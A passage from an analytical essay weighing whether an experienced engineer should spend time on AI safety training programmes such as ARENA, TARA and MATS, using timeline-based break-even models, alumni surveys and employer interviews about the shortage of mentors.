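| AI Futures Project, 65% before 2028 | 0.92 | 1.24 | 40 |
| AI Futures Project, 35% before 2028 | 0.38 | 1.09 | 4.6 |
| Forum reader, 50% within five years | 0.14 | 1.03 | 1.7 |
| Ord, 20% within five years | 0.045 | 1.01 | 1.2 |

On Ord's forecast, a PhD has to make a person only about 20% more useful, which is quite believable. On the AI Futures Project's higher figure, almost nothing could justify a PhD. A twelve-week programme needs a gain of 1% to 24% across the table.

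More broadly, Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it will remain their best in about half of cases after allowing for AI timelines. He reasons that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, so it can lose a fifth of its value and stay ahead.

Ord's list of slow options includes a PhD, a major career change and "training promising students in AI Safety or AI Governance". The last is about teaching, which has its effect through the later careers of many students, whereas an engineer who takes a course can improve only their own. So the guess supports running a programme more directly than it supports attending one.

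It applies to a PhD, but only on timelines similar to Ord's. At a hazard rate of 0.5, a five-year plan keeps 8% of its value, so before that discount it has to be twelve times as valuable as the alternative. The "half the time" figure is also a guess about how far apart people's options usually are, and Ord gives no data for it. He adds that safety work may be worth more now because few people do it, which favours starting early and sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

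A three-month course doesn't need Ord's argument at all, because it isn't a slow option.

His general point about uncertainty does help someone who can't decide between the forecasts. Imagine an engineer who gives equal odds to an average wait of one year and an average wait of ten. Working out the two cases separately and then combining them gives a four-year PhD a multiplier of 1.6. The multiplier is this low because an engineer who starts at once can expect 5.5 years of useful work, most of it in the long case, where a four-year delay loses a limited share of the work. Averaging the two hazard rates, 1 and 0.1, to get 0.55 would wrongly give a multiplier of 9. A reader who favours short timelines would object that a year of work counts for more if AI comes soon. If that is right, the multiplier is higher than 1.6.

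In July 2026, Ord told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months, but he rejected blanket advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. He wants people to specialise so that the community prepares for both early and late arrival. In *Benjamin Todd on why we’re updating our career advice*, Todd makes a similar argument about individuals, saying that a fresh graduate and a senior government official should time their work differently because they have different amounts of influence today. An experienced engineer is closer to the official, having more to offer now than the graduate and probably less to gain from a basic course.

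*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a write-up of the same interview, lists as a common mistake choosing the plan one would regret least over the plan likely to do the most good. An engineer who is in week ten of a fellowship when transformative AI arrives will wish they had started work, but with an average wait of two years, the chance of it arriving before a twelve-week course ends is about 11%. That risk may well be worth taking.

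### When slow investment beats a sprint

A first-year university student published a calculation in 2026 that favours slow preparation much more strongly. It compares two plans. The "sprint" is to get into technical research as fast as possible. The slow plan is to stay at university, build foundations and perhaps help the field to grow. The student treats short and medium timelines as equally likely and gives each plan a number of units of impact:

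| Plan | Short timelines | Medium timelines | Expected impact at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Slow investment | 0 | 50 | 25 |

The slow plan is worth seven times as much as the sprint. If *s* is the probability of short timelines, the sprint is worth 5*s* + 2(1 − *s*) and the slow plan 50(1 − *s*). The two are equal when *s* is 48/53, or about 91%. Only someone more confident than that in short timelines should sprint, and the student thinks such confidence would be hard to defend.

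This result depends almost entirely on the payoff of 50 assigned to the slow plan under medium timelines, which makes it 25 times as valuable as the sprint in that case. The student gives no evidence for the figure, says the numbers are made up and tells readers to try their own. At even odds, a payoff of 7 would make the plans tie, and a payoff of 5 would make the slow plan worth 2.5, so the sprint would win. A payoff of 10 would lower the threshold from 91% to 62%, and a payoff of 20 would lower it to 78%.

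The other entries look questionable too, but they matter less. It's odd that the sprint achieves less when there is more time, since someone who enters the field early can keep learning and working. The student argues that sprinters use up their savings without acquiring deep foundations. But even raising the sprint's payoff under medium timelines from 2 to 15 lowers the threshold only to 87.5%, if the 50 stays the same.

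A payoff of 50 isn't absurd for some people. A student who goes on to found a research group employing dozens of people might do 25 times as much good as one who goes straight into a junior post. An engineer with ten years' experience already has many of the foundations the student hopes to build, so further study is unlikely to multiply their usefulness by anything like 25.

The calculation is also little help in deciding whether such an engineer should take a short course, because the sprint itself includes full-time study of machine learning. Both of the student's plans begin with training, which lasts months in the sprint and years in the other plan. An engineer who agreed with every number in the table and was 95% sure of short timelines would choose the sprint, and could still spend its first twelve weeks in a fellowship.

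## What training programmes do for those who take them

Assuming an average wait of two years for transformative AI, a twelve-week programme is worth an engineer's time if it makes them about 12% more useful, or if it raises their chance of getting a safety job from 25% to 28%. Neither gain sounds hard to achieve, but most of the evidence comes from surveys that the programmes run on their own participants. That evidence is much stronger on where participants end up than on where they would have ended up without the programme.

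### Five weeks at ARENA

ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a full-time bootcamp in a London office that many AI safety researchers share. Each day starts with a lecture. Participants then work through programming exercises in pairs and call over a teaching assistant when they get stuck.

In the optional first week, participants review neural networks. The second week covers transformers, the design behind today's language models, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its output. In the third week participants write reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a model by rewarding good results. In the fourth they design tests for dangerous abilities and build AI agents to put through them. In the last week they do a small project of their own, attend careers talks and speak with former participants.

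ARENA surveyed all 26 people who finished its May–June 2026 course, before it began and again on the last day. They rated their own competence out of ten and estimated how long they would have needed to reach the same level alone:

| Week | Average rating before | Average rating after | Estimated time to learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 weeks |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 weeks |
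| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 weeks |
| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 weeks |

The estimates add up to 9.6 weeks for material that ARENA teaches in four. Even counting the project week, someone who would otherwise study all of it alone would save more than a month by attending. But ARENA closed applications for this course eleven weeks before it began, so anyone who sat idle while waiting would lose more time than the course saved.

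Most of the time saved is on reinforcement learning and neural networks. The evaluations week saves only a day or two, and participants found its exercises less polished than the others. An engineer who wants to build evaluations and already knows some machine learning could probably learn that week's material at home.

These ratings measure confidence, since ARENA didn't set an exam at the end. Most participants thought their first ratings had been about right, but a significant minority said they had underrated themselves, which would make the improvement look bigger than it was. The estimates of how long solo study would take come from people who had just finished a course they enjoyed and hadn't tried learning the material alone. The 29 participants in ARENA's previous course gave a similar average of 9.4 weeks. But the estimate for transformers and interpretability has dropped from 3.5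 weeks to 3.2 and then 2.4 over three courses. Learning alone may be getting easier, though the participants also had different backgrounds.

One participant in the 2026 summer course thought the speed mattered less than having the structure and motivation to do the work at all. If so, the comparison with 9.6 weeks of solo study makes studying alone look better than it is, because many people would never finish.

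### Fourteen Saturdays at TARA

TARA (the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator) teaches people part of ARENA's curriculum while they continue to work or study. The first course ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met on Saturdays from 9:30 to 5:00 and worked in pairs, changing partners each week, with help from a remote teaching assistant. They spent three weeks on foundations, five on transformers and interpretability, three on evaluations and three on a project.

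Participants covered roughly one day of ARENA each Saturday. The whole curriculum would have taken 25 weeks at that pace, so the organisers left out reinforcement learning, the subject where ARENA seems to save people the most time.

The course cost TARA A$18,880, or A$899 per participant, and each additional participant would have cost A$382. Both venues were free and volunteers did much of the organising, so a version with paid staff would cost more. Of the 21 participants, 19 finished. Each participant paid a bond of A$150, which they would get back with A$15 extra if they completed a project and attended at least ten sessions.

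Fourteen Saturdays come to 105 hours, including breaks. Outside the project phase, participants studied for an average of 3 hours 25 minutes during the week, which adds about 38 hours over eleven weeks. The total of about 143 hours is less than four full-time weeks, though it excludes any project work between Saturdays.

The course leaves working days free, so AI safety loses nothing if the hours come out of the engineer's leisure. If they would all have gone into safety work, the loss is about 7% of a working year. With an average wait of two years, an increase of less than 4% in the engineer's usefulness would make up for it.

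All of this assumes that taking the course doesn't change the engineer's other plans. Someone who waits until the course ends to apply for safety jobs delays their start by fourteen weeks, which is longer than a MATS fellowship.

All 19 people who finished TARA answered the final survey. One had accepted a place on a research programme, and three had found part-time safety roles through experience from their projects. Another was turning a project into a paper. Fifteen were more motivated to work in AI safety than before, and one was less motivated because the material was so hard. TARA reported no full-time safety jobs, and the organisers thought they should have done more to guide people towards a next step.

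Four new roles or places for A$18,880 is A$4,720 each, which is very cheap if most of them depended on the course. On average, participants thought they had only a 42% chance of completing the curriculum alone. That is some evidence that TARA taught them things they wouldn't otherwise have learned, although it doesn't show that they needed TARA to find work.

### Three months or more at MATS

MATS fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project in Berkeley or London, usually at 40 hours a week. They have no curriculum to complete. According to *Autumn 2026*, MATS's web page for that fellowship, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps them plan and gets stalled projects moving again.

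How fellows find a project depends on the mentor. Researchers from Anthropic pitch several projects at the start, and fellows have about a week to try some out before MATS assigns projects. Other mentors choose the direction in advance and let the fellow decide how to pursue it. Fellows submit a research plan midway and present their results at a symposium at the end. MATS will sometimes halve the weekly hours for an exceptionally strong candidate with other responsibilities, which could suit an engineer reluctant to leave a job.

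Many fellows continue after the first twelve weeks into an extension of six to twelve months. MATS (2026) estimated that the extension accounts for about 60% of the time people spend in the programme. Fellows who did an earlier, four-month version in 2024 told MATS that after ten weeks they had only just begun to build momentum and were far from having publishable results. An engineer who joins to produce a paper should therefore probably plan on most of a year. Much of that year is direct work rather than delay, so the choice depends on how much the research is worth compared with what the engineer would have done elsewhere.

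### What alumni do afterwards

On the last day of ARENA's 2026 summer course, six of the 26 participants had full-time safety jobs starting within four months. All six had received their offers before the course began. Six others were in hiring processes, two of which had come about because the participant was at ARENA. In the previous course, four of 29 participants were being considered for jobs, one as a direct result of attending.

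Across both courses, three of the 55 participants had a live application they could trace to ARENA by the time they left. That is a small number, but it is very early to count. ARENA expects to know more once the people who were still applying have heard back. It also lists alumni who went on to MATS, METR and AISI, but doesn't publish what share of participants they make up.

Eighteen of the 36 fellows in MATS's 2024 extension took part in a survey and interviews about five months after the programme. Eleven of them (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, and four were doing some safety-related work. Three had no job or other paid position, which MATS called a partial failure of its support for people leaving the programme.

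Half the fellows didn't reply, so the true share working full-time on safety could be far from 61%. It would be 31% if none of the 18 who didn't reply were working full-time on safety, and 81% if all of them were.

The fellows' research output looks better than their job prospects. About three-quarters published something, counting blog posts and code as well as papers. Between 43% and 57% had a paper accepted after peer review, depending on which of two descriptions in the retrospective is correct. Most had hoped to join a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of a fellow who planned to do so and succeeded. One got a technical job at such a company, but not in safety.

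This contrasts with what mentors had predicted. After the winter 2023–24 fellowship, which fed into that extension, mentors told MATS that 41% of the 56 fellows they assessed could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team. Perhaps some could have, given more vacancies or time. But a mentor's view that someone is good enough for a job is weak evidence that they will get one.

### The 80% figure

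In its call for applications for summer 2026, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. In a later announcement, it applied this figure only to alumni who graduated before 2025. Earlier graduates have had more time to find work, while some recent fellows are still in the extension or still looking, so the share for all alumni could well be lower.

Neither announcement defines what it means to work "directly" in AI safety. In the 2024 follow-up, a third of respondents were doing independent research and 22% were taking PhDs, both of which can reasonably count as safety work. One MATS count put only 6% at technical safety organisations, and another put about 17% at established organisations. The "80%" figure therefore does not mean that an engineer has an 80% chance of getting a salaried safety job after MATS.

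Even if the 80% figure is exactly right, it doesn't measure how much MATS helped, because we don't know how many fellows would have entered the field without it. If 70% would have, MATS brought in ten people for every hundred fellows and raised fellows' chance of doing safety work by a factor of 1.14, just above the 1.12 needed to make up for the twelve weeks spent on the programme. If only 20% would have, MATS brought in sixty people per hundred and multiplied fellows' chance by four.

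The first number probably isn't tiny. MATS looks for people with strong motivation to pursue a career in AI safety research, previous technical research, and knowledge of the field equivalent to a BlueDot course. ARENA chooses people partly for how likely they are to go into AI safety, and eight of the 26 in its summer course were already in safety work or another fellowship when they arrived. Choosing such people makes sense for a programme with limited places, but it also means that many of them would have done well without it.

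Alumni who answer surveys are a further selected group. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni answered a MATS survey, about 28% of the 446 fellows MATS had counted by the time it advertised summer 2026. MATS warns that respondents are probably more engaged and successful than other alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound. The employment figures also can't all describe people's current jobs. One summary puts the share at safety organisations at 50–80% or more, while the breakdown by cohort gives 83–100%, and in one cohort apparently everybody also works at a frontier AI company.

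### Comparing fellows with people who just missed out

The obvious improvement would be to follow applicants who narrowly missed getting in. MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026 and put around 63 other applicants on a waiting list. Those who never got off the list should closely resemble the last people to get an offer. If 60% of them were in safety work two years later, compared with 80% of the last people to get an offer, MATS would probably have raised the chance of working in safety by about 20 percentage points for people near the cutoff. The effect might be smaller for the strongest fellows, who have better alternatives.

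The admissions process seems noisy enough for such a comparison to work. When MATS (2026) analysed its own selection process, it found that application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Coding test scores helped to predict who got in but had almost no correlation with those ratings, partly because MATS had already turned away most low scorers. If applications are such a weak guide to who will do well, the people just above and just below the admissions line probably don't differ much.

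There would still be difficulties:

- One cohort is too small. Even if all 183 people replied, a gap of 20 points would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and a gap of 10 points could easily be chance.
- Rejected applicants try again. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. Some of the comparison group would later become fellows, or join another programme.
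- Rejection may put people off. Yale EA, a student effective altruism group, gave this as a reason not to compare the later engagement of people it had accepted and rejected for its own introductory fellowship.

If rejected applicants go to other programmes, the comparison measures how much better MATS is than their next option. That is what an applicant wants to know when choosing, but it would understate the overall effect of fellowships.

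None of the three programmes appears to have published a comparison of this kind. Yale EA checked whether its application scores predicted how engaged the people it accepted became, and found no correlation. Some who had barely got in became extremely engaged. It wasn't an AI safety programme, so this is only a hint that selectors may be worse at spotting promising people than they think.

In an older comment, Kidd suggested that the right comparison for a MATS fellow is a junior researcher who gets a grant, moves to a research hub and hopes to find a mentor there. He added that many rejected applicants are very proficient engineers or researchers who can't find anything better. This is plausible for people at the start of a research career. An experienced engineer's alternative may be a safety job, or a well-paid job elsewhere with safety work at weekends. Comparing that engineer with struggling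 junior researchers would overstate the benefit of MATS.

### A cost-effectiveness model

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* presents a model, built for the Center for AI Safety, that measures the benefits of student programmes in *quality-adjusted research years*. One such year is a year of work done today by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, on a topic as relevant to safety as making models robust to deliberate attack. The model adjusts for the type of researcher, the topic and the date of the work, then subtracts what participants would have done without the programme.

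Its simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. They graduate in two years' time and retire 60 years from now, so they have 58 years of work ahead of them. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. With the programme, those who do will work on safety, and without it they would work on something irrelevant to safety. The expected benefit per student is

0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years

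Ten students yield 11.6 research years, which is 58 for every million dollars.

The example treats work in 2080 as equal in value to work today. The full model discounts research by 20% for each year it is delayed, mainly because early researchers have more influence on a small field. Applying that discount to the example reduces the 58 years of work to the equivalent of 2.87 years. The programme then produces about 2.9 research years per million dollars, a twentieth of the original figure.

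Short timelines would further reduce the work expected from a student. Adding a hazard rate of 0.5 a year to the discount leaves the equivalent of only 0.33 years of work, since there is a good chance that transformative AI arrives before the students graduate. On the same assumptions, an engineer who starts safety work after a twelve-week course contributes the equivalent of 1.17 years. With the discount alone, the engineer contributes about 1.5 times as much as a student who ends up in the same role, and adding the hazard rate raises this to about 3.6 times. So short timelines, usually an argument against training, also strengthen the case for spending training money on experienced people rather than undergraduates.

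The full model's results vary widely between programmes. The Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for high school students, scores 4.7 research years per million dollars, while stipends for undergraduates doing safety research score 340. Paying a talented scientist to switch to safety research for a year scores 170. On these figures, training ranges from a poor use of money to twice as cost-effective as paying for research directly.

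It would be a mistake to rely on any of the model's estimates. The modellers call their assumptions first-pass guesses, most of which they filled in after a moment's thought. The model also counts an engineer as a tenth of a research scientist and a professor as ten scientists, which seems hard to reconcile with what METR pays engineers.

Most importantly, the programme's effect on people's careers is an assumption in the model. In the simple example, no student would have done safety research without the programme. If half of those who became safety researchers would have done so anyway, the benefit would halve. The alumni surveys can't show which case is closer to the truth.

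### Skill, proof and contacts

A programme can make people better at the work, give employers evidence that they are good at it, or introduce them to people who will help them. When asked in the 2025 survey how the fellowship had affected them, MATS alumni named greater research or technical skill 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a reference from their mentor 21 times. Résumés and references both give employers evidence, so alumni mentioned that kind of benefit 51 times in total, though some may have named both.

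When ARENA asked participants what was the most valuable thing they had gained, 18 of the 39 things they mentioned were machine learning skills and knowledge, 12 were connections, and only four were career prospects or direction. This is roughly what one would expect from a five-week course, which has no mentor who could write a detailed reference and seldom leads to a paper.

Contacts made on a training programme can matter a great deal in unusual cases, such as founding an organisation. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says in a testimonial for MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explains that founders need to trust one another, and that at MATS they could get to know each other's work before committing to anything. MATS fellows in the winter 2023–24 cohort reported that lack of mentorship and lack of collaborators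 were among the obstacles that shrank most. A publication record was harder to build in so short a time, and over 60% still saw theirs as an obstacle at the end.

Proof of an applicant's ability helps the field as well as the applicant when it lets an employer avoid a bad hire or find a good one it would otherwise have missed. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and then recommended standardised mentor evaluations, which would let employers compare candidates from different projects.

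An engineer with ten years in industry usually has the technical experience that younger fellows lack. In the 2024 extension survey, most fellows worried about their technical readiness, including the three to five years of software or machine learning engineering that leading AI companies ask for. Experienced engineers are more likely to lack public evidence that they can choose a worthwhile research question and follow it through, and a contact in AI safety who can vouch for them. When MATS selects fellows, it gives more weight to a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation than to any other kind.

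How much an engineer needs to learn depends on their previous work and what they want to do next. Mentors working on the control and oversight of AI systems tend to favour applicants with strong software engineering and soft skills, while those in interpretability put more weight on mathematics and research. A backend engineer who has never trained a model could learn a lot at ARENA, or at TARA without leaving their job. A machine learning engineer would already know much of what ARENA teaches, and would gain more from a MATS project and a mentor's reference at the end of it.

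An engineer with a job offer from METR has evidently given METR enough proof of their ability, and could gain skills and contacts on the job.

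## The shortage of mentors and experienced staff

Learning on the job requires someone to learn from, and few people in AI safety organisations have the time and experience to teach. This makes a first job hard to get without a fellowship, because employers want proof that a newcomer will need little help. But the same shortage weakens the case for training more beginners, because the field may be unable to employ them.

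### What employers said in late 2025

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety organisations, think tanks and government bodies. Most interviews were about technical work, and fewer covered governance. MATS calls the result a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study, so it doesn't report how many people gave each answer. MATS also chose the organisations itself, and it raises money to run a training programme.

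Its main finding is that a shortage of supervisors limits hiring even at organisations with money to hire, which complicates the case for training more beginners. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops. Organisations therefore hire only people who need minimal supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own direction and contribute immediately. Promising juniors stay outside the field, where they are unlikely to become the supervisors it lacks.

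Some large, established organisations had enough senior people to supervise more staff, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring. More training wouldn't have helped applicants to those organisations.

A bad hire uses up supervision, so employers want strong evidence about candidates before hiring them. They told MATS that the best evidence is having worked with the candidate, or an endorsement from a trusted colleague who has, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. An ordinary academic reference is weak evidence, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". A researcher whom the employer knows, and who has supervised many newcomers, can say how the candidate compares with the others.

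The hardest skill to find was *research taste*, which means picking promising questions, keeping a project to a sensible size and deciding what to do next. It is much the same as being able to work without a supervisor. Interviewees also wanted newcomers to have deeper machine learning skills, find their way around large codebases quickly, coordinate across teams, and judge how carefully to write code that may be needed for a day or for years.

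### Production roles and AI tools

At the frontier AI companies, safety research and production work are separate jobs. Researchers try out new ideas, and production engineers build the successful ones into the systems customers use. A production engineer might have to make a model produce less harmful output without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. According to the people MATS interviewed, nobody can study this work outside the companies, and it takes senior software skills that usually come from years in industry.

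The companies fill most of these jobs from their own engineering staff, who already know the systems, though they consider outsiders for safety research, especially people with strong mission alignment or specific expertise, such as in evaluating language models. A fellowship would do little to prepare an engineer with ten years in industry for production work, because the engineer already has the general skills and lacks only knowledge of the company's own systems, which no outside programme can teach. Some interviewees suggested giving fellows a large shared codebase to practise on, but that would mostly help people who have never worked on one.

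AI tools seem to be increasing the advantage of experience. Some teams at frontier companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and teams are moving towards agents that build entire features by themselves. Senior engineers get much more from these tools because they notice and correct badly designed code. Juniors often accept the AI's code as it is, and somebody has to rewrite it later. Over the next two to five years, the organisations expect to need fewer juniors for technical execution.

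These are employers' impressions, and MATS didn't measure anyone's output. If they are right, though, mentoring also displaces more work than it used to, because a senior engineer could spend the same hour directing agents that can do much of a junior's work.

### What changed after 2024

MATS had done a similar study in the winter and spring of 2024. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues (the first name is a forum username) held 31 interviews, each lasting between half an hour and two hours. They used the terms Iterator, Connector and Amplifier to describe whom organisations wanted, and found that it depended mainly on the kind of organisation:

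| Organisation | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Small technical organisations (under 10 staff) | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Growing technical organisations (10–30 staff) | Amplifiers | Iterators |

The companies had a long backlog of experiments for Iterators to run. Most small organisations were pursuing the ideas of one founder, a Connector, and had little use for a second Connector. As these organisations approached about 20 staff, they began to need people who could manage projects and other staff.

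In 2024, yams and colleagues set out to check the common claim that a lack of research leaders was the main thing holding the field back. They found it only partly true. It applied mainly to mid-sized organisations, and even there soft skills often mattered more than deep insight. By late 2025, MATS was describing the shortage of people who can supervise as a major bottleneck for technical organisations generally.

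Employers still wanted Iterators most, but they expected AI to take over much of the work of running experiments, so they increasingly looked for Iterators with excellent research taste. Few organisations had wanted Connectors in 2024, but by late 2025 most of the technical organisations interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. Demand for Amplifiers was growing, particularly in governance, which the first study had largely left out.

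Some of these differences may come from asking different people different questions. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked but had the impression that the three types still made sense and the emphasis was shifting. Employers didn't always agree in their 2024 predictions. It would therefore be risky to spend years training as a Connector on the basis that employers expect to want more of them.

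Both studies also depend on what existing organisations want to hire. One reader of the 2024 study compared asking these organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The answers are useful to an engineer looking for a job, but much less so to one thinking of founding an organisation.

### More fellows than the field can supervise

In April 2026, a newcomer to field-building (recruiting and supporting people in AI safety) reviewed about three years of published evidence on hiring. The reviewer expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. That is four to five times the roughly 500 technical researchers that MATS estimated were in the whole field in early 2024, although the field has grown since then.

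Those fellows will need managers if they are to find jobs. In the discussion of the 2024 study, yams and colleagues estimated that each additional manager lets an organisation employ five to ten more Iterators. If half of the 2026 fellows wanted jobs in AI safety, employers would need another 100 to 250 managers, and as many again for the following year's fellows.

Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS is a little easier to get into, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an analysis of admissions for summer 2026:

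| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Reached the stage of applying to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team of mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

In winter 2023–24, MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants. Applications have since increased fivefold, while the number of places has only doubled. In summer 2026, engineers who chose the compute infrastructure track were the least likely to get in, with six offers for 277 applicants. The low rate could reflect a shortage of suitable mentors as easily as a shortage of good applicants.

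Acceptance rates make places look scarcer than they are, because the same people apply to several programmes. If everyone applied to six fellowships, each fellowship accepted 3% of its applicants, and nobody got more than one offer, 18% of applicants would get a place.

Many of the rejected applicants were good enough to get in. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 forum post comparing rejection letters from about 20 organisations, calls them "near misses" and distinguishes them from people who need more preparation or have chosen the wrong track. The 63 applicants on MATS's waiting list were near misses. Yet the April review found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. Some programmes may have spare desks and stipends but too few applicants whom a busy mentor would want to supervise. MATS has explained its high bar by saying, "We'd rather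 risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant."

The review also identified jobs that employers struggle to fill. Research managers seemed particularly scarce, and they needn't be outstanding researchers. Security specialists were also in strong demand. Nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on the 80,000 Hours board asked for information security skills, but very few programmes taught them. The reviewer thought new training programmes would still be valuable if they recruited more senior people or taught the skills for jobs like these.

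The reviewer advised caution because they had worked in AI safety for only four months. Their estimates of fellows and acceptance rates came partly from their own unpublished research. Many of the available sources were old or unreliable, and it was often unclear whether "research" meant only technical research. The review also relied heavily on Kidd and MATS, so it only weakly confirms the shortage of supervisors described in the MATS interviews. BlueDot's research also suggested such a shortage. The reviewer didn't know how the improving cyber abilities of AI models would change the need for human security specialists.

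### What a mentor's time costs

The break-even calculations so far include only the engineer's time, but mentors give up safety work too. A mentor who spends five hours a week on a fellow for 12 weeks gives up 60 hours, or a week and a half of senior work.

Most mentors spend less than five hours a week in conversation with a fellow. Fellows in winter 2023–24 told MATS that their mentors communicated with them for a median of two hours a week and an average of three. On MATS's programme page *Summer 2026*, the Alignment Research Center offers the usual minimum of one hour a week and adds that two or three hours is "not uncommon".

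But mentors also have to choose their fellows, read drafts and think about the project. MATS found that for summer 2026, about four applicants reached a work test, an interview or a ranking for every one who received an offer. With all of that work included, mentoring may take about five hours a week.

Most mentoring time comes out of research. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 mentors what they would give up to take on one more fellow, 95% named progress on their own projects and 20% named time for their other fellows.

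To make up for the mentor's 60 hours, a fellow has to add the equivalent of a week and a half of senior work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. A fellow works 480 hours in 12 weeks, or eight for each hour of the mentor's. If the fellow would otherwise have done no safety work, an hour of their research only has to be worth an eighth of an hour of the mentor's. A good engineer working on experiments the mentor wanted done could probably manage that before the programme ends.

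An engineer who turned down safety work to attend has more to make up. Suppose that before training they are a third as useful as the mentor. The programme must now repay both the engineer's 12 weeks and the mentor's time. In the constant-hazard model, the break-even multiplier becomes

*m* = exp(λ*d*) × (1 + *c*/(*uW*))

Here *c* is the mentor's time in weeks, *u* is the engineer's usefulness before training as a fraction of the mentor's, and *W* is the average wait for transformative AI in weeks. As before, the model ignores any useful research that the fellow does during the programme. With *u* at one third, the engineer must become more useful by these amounts:

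| Mentor's hours per week | Mentor's total time | Average wait 2 years | Average wait 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12% | 26% |
| 1 | 0.3 weeks | 13% | 28% |
| 2 | 0.6 weeks | 14% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.9 weeks | 15% | 32% |
| 5 | 1.5 weeks | 17% | 37% |

For this engineer, the field loses less from even five hours a week of mentoring than from the engineer's own absence from safety work. The mentor's time matters more when the fellow starts out less useful. With an average wait of two years, a beginner who is only a tenth as useful as the mentor would have to improve by 28% to make up for five hours a week of mentoring. Beginners also tend to improve faster, so this may not be harder for them to achieve.

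If the programme makes a difference to the career of only one fellow in four, that fellow must contribute enough to make up for the six weeks of senior staff time spent on all four.

The mentor's time could cost as much as everything else a programme pays for. MATS calculated from answers to the winter 2023–24 survey that mentors valued a productive hour at about $690 on average. At that rate, 60 hours comes to $41,400, almost the same as the $40,800 Kidd gave for the cost of an additional fellow. The hourly figure is probably too high, because it is based on how much mentors valued a research manager's help, which did more than save them time.

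Research managers don't seem to have saved mentors much time. The median mentor gained four productive hours over the ten-week programme. When asked whether they would have given fellows this kind of support themselves, 57% of mentors said "probably not", so fellows got extra help. Among mentors who had a research manager, 40% suggested that the manager could have had more research experience, which would be a good reason to recruit experienced people to the job.

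Fellowship mentors are less scarce than people often say. In winter 2023–24, MATS had about 20 mentors for 63 fellows, and most of the mentors wanted more fellows than MATS could fund. MATS reports that by summer 2026 it had 100 mentors for 120 fellows, and it has since moved to three cohorts a year. Many researchers can spare a few hours a week for three months, but it seems that far fewer can supervise a permanent employee indefinitely. If fellowships keep growing faster than employers' capacity to supervise new staff, more fellows will finish and find no job.

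### Programmes as a filter

Because employers are short of supervisors, a fellowship can be valuable even if the fellow learns little. A mentor who has worked with someone for 12 weeks can give the kind of reference employers trust most. MATS uses such references itself and, according to its *Frequently asked questions*, sends applicants' referees a form with its own questions so that they don't have to write a letter.

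An accurate reference can save a lot of senior time. Suppose an organisation hires someone who turns out to need five hours of supervision a week, and lets them go after six months. The supervision takes 130 hours, so a fellowship that prevents one such hire saves more senior time than it takes to mentor two fellows at the same weekly rate.

MATS has openly said that much of its value comes from choosing the right people. In 2024, yams and colleagues wrote that it usually takes years to become a useful contributor, so a ten-week programme has to depend heavily on identifying people who are nearly ready. They preferred applicants who were "90 percent of the way there". This partly supports skipping the programme, since an engineer who is already that good has little left to learn from it, but the engineer may still need somebody to recognise their ability.

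Three-month projects may be too short to identify the people employers most want. Organisations told MATS that these projects often don't show whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close supervision. They wanted to watch candidates for longer in realistic conditions. Some also suggested four-week work trials designed purely for hiring, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research.

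A four-week trial should be enough to show whether an engineer can work in an organisation's codebase and get on with the team, but it is probably too short to show whether they choose good research questions. An engineer who wants to run experiments on another person's agenda would do better with a trial than a fellowship, if an employer offered one. With an average wait of two years, the trial needs to make the engineer only 4% more useful to offset the time it takes, compared with 12% for a fellowship. However, a candidate who fails the trial has had little time to produce a paper or earn a reference that would help elsewhere.

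### Why the shortage favours experienced engineers

Training juniors would eventually ease the shortage, because some of them would go on to supervise others, but the field may not have enough time for this. If a beginner takes three years to become a capable supervisor, the chance of getting that far before transformative AI arrives is only 22% if the average wait for it is two years, and 55% if the average wait is five. People with short timelines therefore have good reason to prefer recruits who can already work alone or manage a team.

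An engineer who can work alone takes little of anyone's time, and one who can manage a team lets an organisation hire people it would otherwise turn away. A common answer in the 2024 interviews was a wish for 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. yams and colleagues suggested crediting a manager with about half of the team's output, which would make one manager worth 2.5 to 5 employees. That rough estimate holds only if good people are waiting to be hired, which is probably the case with so many fellows finishing programmes.

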